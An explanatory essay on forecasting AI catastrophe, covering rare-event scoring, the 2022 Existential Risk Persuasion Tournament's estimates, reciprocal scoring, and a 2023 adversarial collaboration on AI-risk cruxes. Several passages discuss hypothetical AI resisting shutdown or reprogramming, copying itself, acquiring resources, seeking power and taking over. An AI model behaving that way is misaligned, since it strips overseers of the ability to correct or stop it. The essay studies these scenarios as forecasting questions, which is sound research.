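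The platforms overestimated technological events on average. That average comes from questions that resolved within a few years, so it is weak evidence about the size, or even the direction, of the error in a forecast of AI catastrophe by 2100. The direction of such errors also varies with the questions. In the 25-year study, forecasters overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons and underestimated border changes.

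Unlike tournaments, large platforms have enough questions to test fairly small probabilities. If 10,000 independent contracts were priced at 1%, the share that paid out would have a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points, so a true rate of 2% would be easy to detect. This test works only for kinds of events that happen often enough to count. A market on human extinction has the further problem that nobody who bet on extinction could collect.

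### The arithmetic of rare events

In a 2022 tournament, the median chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. Suppose that one person gives each of 100 independent events a 0.38% chance, and another gives each of them 3%. If none of the events happens, the first person looks better, but not by much.

If the first person is right, the chance that nothing happens is 0.9962^100, or about 68%. If the second person is right, it is 0.97^100, or about 4.8%. The result therefore favours the first person by about 14 to 1. Someone who started by thinking the second person ten times as likely to be right would now give the first about a 59% chance of being right.

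If one of the 100 events happens, the evidence still favours the first person by 1.8 to 1, but if two happen, it favours the second by 4.6 to 1. The calculation assumes that the events are independent. If one underlying cause could trigger many of them, seeing none of the 100 happen might provide little more evidence than seeing a single event not happen.

The two people's Brier scores barely differ. When nothing happens, the first person's average is 0.000014 and the second's is 0.0009. Their total logarithmic scores differ by 2.67, the natural logarithm of the 14-to-1 ratio.

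Researchers cannot score forecasts of human extinction against a set of 100 comparable events, because there is only one humanity. Its survival to 2100 would favour a forecast of 0.38% over one of 3% by only 1.03 to 1, and nobody would be left to score the forecasts if it went extinct. Researchers can check whether people who forecast AI progress accurately over a year or two hold different views of the long-term risk from less accurate forecasters, but that tests the long-term forecasts only indirectly.

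The 25-year study had a practical version of this problem, because its forecasters could answer only in steps of 10 percentage points and were told to round down to zero if the chance seemed closer to zero than to 10%. As a result, 65% of answers were zero. A forecaster who thought the chance was 0.38% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was 3%. Tetlock and colleagues now say they should have used a finer scale.

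Small risks also accumulate over time, and people often miscalculate the total. If an event has probability f in each period and the periods are independent, the probability that it happens at least once in T periods is 1 − (1 − f)^T. A 1% chance of nuclear war each year therefore gives a 63.4% chance over a century. People who add the yearly risks get 100%, and people who average them get 1%. A 3% risk over a century is about 0.03% a year if the risk is constant. A forecaster who has practised on three-month questions may never have had to think about probabilities that small.

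### Taleb's objection to yes-or-no questions

Taleb's criticism of forecasting tournaments would apply even to a forecaster whose probabilities were perfect. A yes-or-no question resolves on whether something crosses a threshold, but the harm usually depends on how far past the threshold it goes. Taleb and Tetlock set out this distinction in a 2013 paper on binary predictions and real exposure to risk.

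The distinction hardly matters for something like human height, because a man over two metres tall is almost certainly not over three. Wars and pandemics are different, because the largest ones account for much of the total harm. Researchers often describe such quantities with a power law, in which the chance of exceeding a size x is proportional to x raised to the power −α. If α is greater than 1, the average size of the events above a threshold K is αK/(α − 1).

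Suppose two forecasters both give a 5% chance of a war that kills at least 10,000 people. One thinks α is 2, so the average war above the threshold would kill 20,000. The other thinks α is 1.1, which makes the average 110,000. They would get the same Brier score, though the second expects five and a half times as many deaths. They disagree even more about the worst cases. If the war passes 10,000 deaths, the first gives it one chance in 10,000 of passing a million, and the second gives it about one in 160.

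Someone can therefore have a good record on yes-or-no questions and still make disastrous decisions. A trader who earns $1 in each of 99 years and loses $200 in the hundredth is right 99% of the time but ends up $101 poorer. Taleb also argues that α is hard to estimate reliably from past data, because the most informative events have rarely or never happened. In a 2022 paper with Yaneer Bar-Yam and Pasquale Cirillo, he concluded that people can learn little about this kind of risk from tournaments, and that where ruin is possible, they should take precautions without waiting for a good forecast.

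Tetlock, Lu and Mellers replied in *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022) that the tournaments were designed to help intelligence analysts give better probabilities, which required questions that resolved quickly, and were never meant to measure extreme risks. They described the tournaments and Taleb's programme as complementary. Tournaments reward people for catching real events without raising many false alarms, while Taleb will accept many false alarms to avoid missing a catastrophe. But there are more possible catastrophes than anyone has the resources to prevent, and choosing which to address requires at least a rough sense of which are likelier. Tetlock and his co-authors conceded that nobody knows how far their methods improve probabilities for rare, extreme events.

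Organisers can find out some of what forecasters believe about the size of a disaster by asking about several thresholds, such as 10,000, a million and 100 million deaths, though the highest thresholds are the hardest to score. The objection about size has little force for extinction, because the outcome can't be worse than everyone dying. It matters more for "AI catastrophe" in the sense of more than 10% of humanity dying, which covers everything from about 800 million deaths to nearly all of humanity. Taleb's doubts about estimating very small probabilities apply to both extinction and catastrophe.

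## The 2022 tournament on existential risk

From June to October 2022, FRI ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which superforecasters and domain experts estimated how likely AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other dangers were to kill much or all of humanity. Most of the questions won't have answers for decades. FRI offered participants money to change each other's minds.

### Participants, stages and prizes

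The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Rose Hadshar's summary, written with FRI, reverses these numbers, but it also includes answers on AI from 88 superforecasters, so there must have been more than 80 of them. Two analysts classified the experts by their publications and work history, and a third person helped settle disagreements. Only about 30 counted as AI experts, so the expert medians on AI come from a small group.

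The tournament had four stages. Participants first made private forecasts and wrote down their reasons. They then discussed the questions in teams, which by the later stages included both superforecasters and experts. Members read each other's notes, commented and revised their own forecasts, and each team wrote a summary of the arguments on both sides. The 59 questions, many of which required forecasts for several dates, ranged from AI benchmarks and renewable energy to human extinction.

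FRI could reward accuracy in the usual way only on questions that would resolve fairly soon. For dates after 2030, it used a method called reciprocal scoring. It also gave prizes for written explanations that persuaded other participants.

### Reciprocal scoring

Reciprocal scoring rewards people for predicting other people's forecasts. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes the basic version, in which the organisers divide forecasters with strong records into two separate groups and ask each person to predict the other group's median. People who come closer win more, and the organisers can pay them within days.

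This works only if the truth is the easiest thing for people to agree on. The paper gives an example in which Anna, Bob and Charlie win a prize if they all give the same figure for deaths from pandemics over the next century. They could all say 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling. Once they all settle on the same figure, nobody gains by switching alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does careful work, and expect careful work to lead everyone to the same answer, they can win only by doing it too.

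The paper also has a more general model. The best possible forecast is θ, and each forecaster's research gives her a noisy estimate of it. She wants her forecast f to be close to θ, because she cares about being right, and close to the others' average forecast m, because that wins the prize. If α is the weight she puts on the truth and π the weight she puts on the prize, her best answer is

f = (α × her estimate of θ + π × her estimate of m) / (α + π).

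If everyone's research is unbiased, her estimate of θ is also her best guess of what the others will say, so she should report that estimate. A larger prize gives her a reason to do more research.

The result depends on the assumption that nobody is biased. A forecaster whose own research points to a 2% risk, but who expects the others to say 10%, should answer 6% if she cares equally about the truth and the prize. Karger and colleagues reply that people with strong records have little reason to expect bias from one another. That is reasonable for elections or oil prices, but whether superforecasters or experts are biased about AI is the question in dispute. A group whose members all made the same mistake could still predict each other's answers perfectly.

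The paper acknowledges three other weaknesses. Forecasters may be lazy, they may collude with friends in the other group, and they do better if they ignore information that others don't have. To address the last problem, the paper suggests large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people in the other group has an independent 10% chance of finding the same article, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5%. Large teams help less with understanding that takes years to acquire, which is what experts are supposed to contribute.

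The XPT reduced the pressure to conform by asking participants for their own forecasts and, separately, for predictions of what the experts and the superforecasters would say. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had proposed this arrangement, calling it "shadowing". A dissenter can forecast 2% herself and predict 10% for the others without losing money. But the prize then rewards only her predictions of other people, so only her own conscientiousness makes her careful about the 2%. The paper advised treating scores based on such predictions "warily, as imperfect proxies" for ordinary measures of accuracy.

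Karger, Monrad and colleagues tested the basic method in June 2021. They asked 1,284 people recruited online to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, such as COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. Participants were randomly assigned to three groups. One group could win prizes for accuracy, another could win prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters, and the third entered a lottery that didn't depend on accuracy. On the main measure, where lower scores are better, the median was −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the matching group and −0.34 for the lottery group. The accuracy group did slightly better than the matching group on a second measure, which covered the full range of outcomes people thought possible.

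This is good evidence that rewarding people for predicting superforecasters' answers can motivate them almost as well as rewarding them for predicting events. But the events were less than four weeks away, and anyone could look up recent figures for most of them. There are no such figures for human extinction, so people trying to guess each other's answers may settle on a published number.

### The estimates

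The table gives the median forecasts for AI. A catastrophe means that AI causes the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction means that it reduces the population below 5,000.

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
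| AI extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Participants also estimated the total risk from all causes. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. People sometimes mistake the extinction figures for estimates about AI, as Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, did in the podcast interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*.

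The groups disagreed more, in relative terms, about the near future. The AI experts' estimate of the probability of extinction was 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, 37 times for 2050 and 8 times for 2100. The ratio for 2030 deserves little weight, because it compares one chance in a million with one in 5,000, and neither group had practice estimating such small probabilities.

FRI reports that the experts and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war, measured in percentage points. But the ratios between their estimates are similar for the two risks. A commenter on FRI's announcement notes that the experts put extinction from nuclear war by 2100 at 0.55%, 7.4 times the superforecasters' 0.074%. For AI the ratio is 7.9. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear weapons and biological threats, so much of the disagreement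 seems to be about catastrophes in general rather than AI alone.

The medians also don't show how much people disagreed within each group, where individual estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI differed by several orders of magnitude. The confidence intervals around the medians are fairly narrow because they describe how precisely the study measured each group's median, not how certain any forecaster was.

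### Assuming that advanced AI arrives

After the tournament, FRI asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070. It defined this as AI that could cheaply replace all human labour, or that transformed the world to a similar degree. Among the 78 superforecasters who answered, the median chance of extinction from AI by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%. Among the experts, 21 to 23 of whom answered, it rose from 2% to 6%. The starting figures are lower than those in the table because they cover only the people who completed this survey. Some writers compare the superforecasters' 1% with the table's 0.38%, which understates the increase.

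Someone who gave the superforecasters' median answers could not, without contradiction, put the chance of advanced AI by 2070 above 22.5%, because that chance multiplied by 1% can't exceed the overall risk of 0.225%. The same calculation for the experts gives a limit of one third. A group's medians don't have to be consistent in this way, but these suggest that many participants thought such AI was unlikely within 50 years.

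Different expectations about when advanced AI will arrive explain only a small part of the gap, because the experts' estimate was still six times the superforecasters' when both groups assumed that it would arrive. The size of the gap also depended on how the survey worded this assumption. When it asked people to assume a year in which world output rose more than 15% above its previous peak, the superforecasters again said 1%, but the experts said 3%.

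The two groups agreed more about what to do. Both gave AI the largest share when asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among different risks. In the survey after the tournament, the superforecasters also divided $50 billion in an imagined world that spent nothing on catastrophic risks, and they put nuclear war first and AI second. Hadshar suggests that they thought AI was underfunded at the time, even though they considered nuclear war the more likely catastrophe.

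### The arguments about extinction

In the teams' summaries, sceptics often pointed out how hard it would be to kill everyone. One team noted that about two million people live in the Sahara and about ten thousand people live in groups with no contact with the outside world. An AI seeking resources or trying to avoid being switched off would have little reason to hunt them down. Sceptics also expected people to fight back, governments to regulate AI, and armed forces to keep it away from nuclear weapons. Some added that earlier predictions of imminent human-level AI had failed.

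The worried participants replied that an AI wouldn't need to hunt anyone. One team imagined a system that lowers atmospheric oxygen to stop metal from corroding, without regard for living things. Others argued that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to prevent people from shutting it down or reprogramming it. They also doubted that humans would keep control of critical systems, since armed forces want faster decisions and companies want efficiency.

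The superforecasters and AI experts disagreed mainly about whether AI would cause a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. The experts' median estimate of the risk by 2100 was 5.6 times the superforecasters' for catastrophe and 7.9 times for extinction. If the groups had disagreed mainly about how hard it would be to kill everyone, which matters much more for extinction, they should have been much closer on catastrophe. Judging by the medians, the superforecasters considered extinction 18% as likely as catastrophe, and the AI experts considered it 25% as likely.

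### Why so few people changed their minds

Few participants changed their minds during the tournament, even among the most active, and despite the prizes for persuasion. Several later wrote about why.

Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, thought the discussion covered too many questions. Scott Alexander quotes his account in *The Extinction Tournament* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023). The organisers asked people to concentrate on at least 15 assigned questions and encouraged them to look at more. McCluskey would have preferred to discuss a few cruxes, such as how suddenly AI would go from human ability to far beyond it. The persuasion stages lasted nearly three months, but his team got little from them after the first couple of weeks.

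McCluskey also found that many superforecasters saw recent progress in AI as more of the hype that had led to disappointment before. McCluskey's one clear success was with someone who doubted that an AI could ever understand cause and effect. McCluskey pointed this person to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed mathematical methods for causal reasoning, and the problem then seemed solvable. But this person probably had other doubts that never came up.

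In comments on FRI's announcement, other participants described practical problems. One spent about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast about pandemics and often waited more than a week for a response, by which time they had forgotten the reasoning behind the forecast. They knew most of their teammates only by anonymous usernames, and the teammates' notes seemed hastily written. Another doubted that people could settle such complex disagreements in written comments and had wanted to set up calls.

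Some participants contributed little. One, whose comment appears under Hadshar's summary, estimated that only about a third of their team joined the discussion. Another reported that people gave an event a higher chance of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which is inconsistent because the later deadline includes the earlier one. Among experts, 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters. The superforecasters may therefore have had fewer chances to hear from specialists than the organizers intended.

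These problems probably made the debate worse, but they may not be the main reason people didn't converge. In 2023, FRI arranged a longer and closer discussion between people who were worried about AI and people who weren't, and their views hardly converged either.

The tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so later events might have changed the minds of forecasters whom arguments had not persuaded. Alexander reports that FRI asked a few participants again in May 2023, after the release of the more powerful GPT-4, and that most kept their forecasts. But forecasters on Metaculus raised their estimate of an AI catastrophe from 6% to 15% between summer 2022 and summer 2023. Alexander calculated that the same proportional increase would raise the superforecasters' estimate from 2.13% to about 5%, still well below the AI experts' 12%.

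### How the experts were recruited

About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and many of its members consider AI one of the greatest dangers to humanity. If FRI had recruited a wider range of experts, their median might well have been lower.

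FRI had trouble finding experts who would commit to the tournament. Superforecasters already spent months on forecasts as a hobby, but this was an unusual commitment for most academics. One commenter on FRI's announcement suggested that the experts who joined and stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas, and so more willing to accept that AI might cause human extinction. The commenter proposed giving all participants personality tests and recruiting a comparison group of researchers from unrelated fields.

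People who had good reasons to worry about AI would also be more likely to attend such meetings, so the 42% doesn't show that the experts were wrong. The experts also didn't simply repeat the movement's best-known estimates. The philosopher Toby Ord, one of its founders, had put the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war over the next century at 0.1%, while the experts put the chance of extinction alone from nuclear war at 0.55%, over a shorter period.

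High estimates also appeared outside the XPT. In a 2022 survey of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts, the median estimate of the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction was 5%. But only 17% of the researchers who received the survey replied, and those who were worried may have been more likely to reply.

A direct test would compare experts who had attended the meetups with those who had not. The result would be very uncertain because there were only about 30 AI experts, and those who attended might also have differed from the others in what they knew.

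### Percentages and odds

FRI asked 912 college graduates some of the same questions. Their median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, FRI gave people from the same sample ten examples of probabilities, from a coin toss at 1 in 2 to a random newborn becoming US president at 1 in 10 million, then asked for their estimates in the form "1 in X". The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

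The first of these answers is 750,000 times lower than before. The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so it doesn't show which had the larger effect. It is hard to treat either the 5% or the 1 in 15 million as something these people believed. Most had probably never thought about the question and picked a number that seemed small on the scale in front of them.

An FRI employee, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a much weaker effect in the tournament itself, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters have more practice with probabilities. This seems likely, but a much weaker effect could still matter. A change of format that lowered the AI experts' estimate tenfold would take it from 3% to 0.3%, slightly below the superforecasters' median.

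Both groups answered the same questions in percentages, so the format could explain why they differed only if it affected the experts more. One commenter on Hadshar's summary thinks it did. The background material listed seven earlier estimates of the risk from AI, four of them exactly 5%. In the commenter's view, the experts stayed close to these numbers, while the superforecasters gave them less weight because they recognised that most came from the same community.

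A participant who put the risk of extinction from AI at 22% suspected the opposite. The question documents mentioned Ord's estimate of 10%, and this participant thought people treated it as the extreme view and didn't want to seem even crazier by going higher. Nobody has tested either explanation. Reciprocal scoring may have made the listed numbers more influential, since a published figure is a convenient guess at what other people will say.

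Karger says in the podcast interview that researchers don't know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events, and that the XPT's numbers may be too high or too low. The comparison between the groups is more reliable than the numbers, because a distortion that affected both groups equally would leave their ratio unchanged.

### Knowledge and worry

Karger offers two explanations for the gap. Superforecasters may not know enough about the subject, or experts may be biased towards thinking the risks are high.

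McCluskey's account gives some support to the first. People who followed AI through news headlines had seen 75 years of exaggerated promises and could reasonably expect more. Alexander was unimpressed by the sceptics' arguments as McCluskey described them, and doubted that newcomers could understand the subject after a few months of discussing it among dozens of other questions. But McCluskey didn't notice anyone with substantial machine learning expertise among the experts either. FRI had apparently chosen them for respectable publications on catastrophic risks, which can be written without building AI systems.

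The superforecasters also expected AI progress to continue. On three questions about how well AI would do on standard tests by 2030, the two groups' forecasts differed little or not at all. The groups were about equally accurate on the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to resolve, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. If the superforecasters lacked knowledge, it was probably more about the consequences of AI progress than its pace. McCluskey thinks much of the disagreement was over whether high test scores indicated general intelligence or only skill at narrow tasks.

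The second explanation is that people choose to study a danger because they already fear it. This would apply to nuclear weapons as much as to AI, which fits the similar ratios for the two risks. But superforecasters are also a selected group. They earned the title on questions where change was uncommon, so expecting things to stay the same often worked. That habit could make them underestimate the risk of an unprecedented event. Selection may therefore have raised the experts' estimates and lowered the superforecasters', and the XPT can't show which effect was larger.

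The people who were best at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of risk, so reciprocal scores might seem to help settle the disagreement. Among the top fifth of superforecasters by reciprocal score (16 people), the median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088%. Among the top fifth of AI experts (only five people), it was 0.24%, less than a tenth of the figure for all the AI experts.

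This pattern has other explanations. The superforecasters scored better than the experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, and the two groups predicted the experts about equally well. As Hadshar notes, superforecasters are a small community whose members have spent years discussing forecasts with one another. People also tend to assume that others think as they do, which misleads them more the further their opinion is from the group's. The participants most worried about AI did overestimate other people's forecasts of the risk. A good reciprocal score may therefore reflect having typical opinions as much as good judgement.

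### Samotsvety's higher estimates

Some forecasters with strong records have given much higher estimates than the XPT's superforecasters. Samotsvety is a small forecasting group that has done well in several competitions. In 2022 its members estimated a 25% chance that misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend) would take over by 2100.

A takeover need not kill anyone, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the superforecasters' estimates. But the difference in definitions can reconcile a 25% chance of takeover with a 2.13% chance of an AI catastrophe only if no more than about one takeover in twelve would kill a tenth of humanity within five years.

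In October 2024 Samotsvety published forecasts of disasters that would kill more than a million people in a single year within the next ten years. For AI, six members gave 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%. The group combined these by taking the geometric mean of the odds, which gives just under 10%, while a simple average would give 17%. One member reached 40% by giving superintelligent AI a 40% chance of arriving within ten years, with a 70% chance of a million deaths if it did and 20% if it did not (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 40%). This estimate includes wars fought with AI, and its threshold of a million deaths is far lower than the roughly 800 million in the XPT's definition of a catastrophe.

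Another commenter on FRI's announcement pointed out that Samotsvety, Metaculus and the other groups Alexander had singled out for doing well in two yearly forecasting contests gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The commenter also warned that there were very few such examples and that ties between communities complicated the comparison. The doubts about how the XPT's experts were selected may also apply to Samotsvety. Its members also disagree widely. The highest of their six estimates for AI in 2024 was 40 times the lowest.

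## A structured debate between people who disagree about AI risk

Participants in the 2022 tournament had complained that it spread their attention over too many questions and that few specialists took part. In April and May 2023, FRI ran a smaller, more intensive project, partly to find out whether these problems explained why so few people had changed their minds. The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which people on opposing sides show that they can state each other's views fairly and then agree on what evidence would move each of them. FRI published the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024). A journal article, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), followed in *Risk Analysis*.

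### Participants and method

FRI chose 11 sceptics from the 2022 tournament, nine of them superforecasters and two domain experts. All had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%, and they had stood out for well-argued forecasts and a cooperative manner. To find 11 people who were concerned about AI, FRI began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, and then looked more widely for AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. FRI expected each person in this group to put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI above 10%. Several of them had strong public records on short-range forecasts.

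The project lasted eight weeks, and FRI paid participants for up to ten hours a week. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Sceptics had extra reading on AI risk and three question sessions with specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. They also chose to spend more time on their forecasts.

Most of the debate took place on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other group, in which the two summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. FRI staff moderated about 35 of these calls.

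### Estimates before and after

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either human extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse" that began before then. A collapse would count as unrecoverable if, for at least a million years, the world economy produced less than $1 trillion a year (in 2022 dollars) or the human population stayed below one million. AI would count as the cause if more than 80% of a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers believed the catastrophe would not have happened without AI developments after 2022.

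| Group | Median before | Median after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |

Nearly all of the small convergence came from the concerned group, and the sceptics' arguments seem to have caused little of it. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said this was because governments and the public had responded to AI more seriously than they expected since the release of GPT-4 that March. Another had learned that the arrival of humans caused fewer extinctions than they had assumed. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them. FRI had no comparison group that followed the news without debating, so it can't say how much people would have changed their estimates without the debate.

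FRI also asked for the chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median was 32% in the concerned group and 1% among the sceptics, a ratio of about 30 to 1, compared with more than 150 to 1 for existential catastrophe. The smaller ratio suggests that some of the disagreement was about whether anyone would survive. However, the gap in percentage points was wider, at 31 compared with about 20 for existential catastrophe.

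### Measuring a crux

Participants and FRI staff came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes, most of them about events by 2030. FRI turned the most promising into 33 questions for ten-minute forecasts and four questions for forecasts of about an hour. On each question, participants estimated the chance that the event would happen and the chance of an existential catastrophe if it did. FRI used these two numbers and the participant's overall estimate of the risk of catastrophe to calculate the chance of a catastrophe if the event did not happen.

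Rosenberg and colleagues ranked the questions by two measures. The value of information is how much a person expects the answer to improve her own forecast. The value of discrimination is how much the answer should narrow the gap between two people's forecasts.

The table shows forecasts by a sceptic (alias Blake) and a concerned participant (alias Yael). Their crux was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown outside a controlled environment. METR is an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities.

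| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of existential catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance that METR finds these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Chance of catastrophe if it does | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Chance of catastrophe if it does not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Let p be a person's current estimate, c the chance that the crux resolves as yes, and p₁ and p₀ the estimates after a yes and a no. Then

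value of information = H(p) − [c × H(p₁) + (1 − c) × H(p₀)],

where H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). This is the logarithmic score a person expects when she states her true belief, and lower is better. It is worst at 50% and falls to zero as p approaches 0 or 100%.

Yael's expected score is now 0.538. A yes would worsen it to 0.615, because Yael's forecast would rise to 30.5%, which is closer to 50%, and a no would improve it to 0.492. Weighted by the 31.5% chance of a yes, the average is 0.531, an improvement of about 0.007. The largest possible improvement is the full 0.538, from learning for certain whether AI will cause a catastrophe, so the crux is worth about 1.4% of perfect knowledge to Yael. It is worth only about 0.01% to Blake, whose forecast would hardly move.

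The value of discrimination is based on the gap between two people, which is the sum of what each would gain on the logarithmic score by adopting the other's forecast if the other were right. This equals the difference between their probabilities multiplied by the difference between their log odds. For Blake and Yael, the gap is 1.135 now and would be 1.603 after a yes and 0.923 after a no. They disagree about how likely a yes is, so the method uses the geometric mean of their odds, which gives a probability of 22.2%. The expected gap is 0.222 × 1.603 + 0.778 × 0.923 = 1.074, about 5% smaller than the current one.

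The same weighting narrows the gap from 22.7 to 21.7 percentage points. Rosenberg and colleagues report 21.48, apparently because they applied the 5.35% reduction from the logarithmic measure to the original 22.7 points.

The narrowing comes from using a compromise between the two forecasters' probabilities of a yes. By Yael's figure of 31.5%, the gap should stay almost the same on average, because a consistent forecaster can't expect her estimate to fall. By Blake's figure of 15%, it should shrink by about 1.8 points, because Blake thinks Yael will probably get reassuring news. A question scores well on this measure when the two sides make different predictions about it and the answer would meaningfully change at least one side's estimate of the risk.

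### The highest-ranked cruxes

The table gives the median shares of the gap across all 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant. A negative share means the answer should widen the gap. All the events have a deadline of 2030.

| Event | Chance (concerned) | Chance (sceptics) | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 5.4% |
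| A robot assembles a complex model car from written instructions | 20% | 5% | 2.8% |
| Two major powers declare war on each other for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | 2.1% |
| Developers disable a costly AI system after it seeks power | 30% | 5% | 2.0% |
| AI causes over 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage in three days | 17% | 3% | 1.6% |
| AI writes and releases better AI-writing software without being asked | 10% | 2% | 1.6% |
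| The computing needed for a leading result falls 100-fold within a month | 15% | 2% | 1.4% |
| The US adopts at least four of 12 proposed AI policies | 65% | 15% | −7.1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 3% | −10.3% |

The METR question was the best crux for 49 of the 121 pairs, counting its ten-minute and one-hour versions together. The second-ranked question was the best crux for only seven pairs.

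In every row, the concerned group thought the event more likely than the sceptics did. Most concerned participants would find the first seven events alarming, so they would be reassured if the sceptics were right and the events did not happen. They would find the last two events reassuring, so they would become more worried if those did not happen, while the typical sceptic's estimate would stay the same. The good cruxes in this study were therefore mostly alarming events whose absence would lower the concerned group's higher estimate, and seldom events that would move both groups towards the middle.

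The two groups would learn most from different questions. For the concerned group, the most informative question due by 2030 was whether the alignment researchers, who study how to make AI pursue the goals its developers intend, would halve their estimates of the risk. The answer was 2.4% as valuable as perfect knowledge to the median member of that group, and had no value to the median sceptic. For the sceptics, the most informative question was whether the median superforecaster from the 2022 tournament would put the risk at 5% or more by 2030, and its answer was 1.2% as valuable as perfect knowledge. Each group would learn most from whether people it already agreed with changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think these questions were informative mostly because such a change would suggest that important new evidence had appeared.

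Six questions had no value for the median member of either group, including whether US economic growth would average at least 4% a year and whether the government would require tests of AI systems before release. There was also little value in the question of whether AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved Hilbert problem or a Millennium Prize problem by 2030. The sceptics gave this a 20% chance and the concerned group 10%. If it happened, the median sceptic would raise their estimate of AI risk from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant would become slightly less worried.

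These rankings are rough. When FRI drew repeated random samples from the participants, the concerned group's top few questions kept their places, but much of the sceptics' ranking was noise. Conditional forecasts could also change a lot with more thought. One question described two AI disasters within three years, the second much larger than the first. After ten minutes, the median concerned participant said this would raise the chance of an existential catastrophe to 37%. After about an hour, the median answer was 17%, below the group's starting estimate. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%.

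### Effort and understanding

Lack of effort probably doesn't explain the disagreement, since participants spent 25 to 100 hours on the project and most of the sceptics had met specialists. At the end, FRI checked whether participants understood both sides by asking them to list the three best arguments for each. The lists largely matched, and some of the arguments had also appeared in the 2022 tournament. Concerned participants could explain the sceptics' arguments that extinction requires many things to go wrong and that the case for alarm is mostly theoretical, while sceptics could explain the concerned group's arguments that alignment is a hard technical problem and that competition discourages caution.

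The report's summary calls this moderate evidence against poor engagement or misunderstanding, while its conclusion calls it strong. "Moderate" fits better, because listing an argument is easier than judging how much weight it deserves. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary also noticed that the sceptics' version of the concerned group's list left out the group's own first argument, that human survival requires many things to go right.

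Adversarial collaborations often end without a clear change of mind. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in them. About 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% that they had not, and 41% that it was complicated. Some of those scholars had run studies together and could point to new results, while FRI's participants had only arguments, and most of the evidence they agreed to look for won't be available until 2030.

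### Expectations for 2030 and beyond

The groups still disagreed about the risk when they assumed the same events, so their disagreement was not only about what AI would do by 2030. Assuming that METR finds the dangerous abilities, the median concerned participant put the chance of a catastrophe at 25% and the median sceptic put it at 1%. Assuming that METR does not find them, the figures were 23% and 0.1%.

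The size of the effect depends partly on the starting estimate. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't, without contradicting herself, think she has more than a 10% chance of later raising it to 1%, so no near-term question can have a large expected effect on her estimate in percentage points. But if an alarming METR report led her to raise her estimate tenfold, that would still be a large change of mind.

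People may also imagine different events when they read the same question. If the question is about an AI that resists shutdown, a worried person may picture a system defying a government, while a sceptic may picture a harmless result that meets the criteria on a technicality. FRI also did not ask what people would think if several cruxes resolved together, so the shares in the table can't simply be added up.

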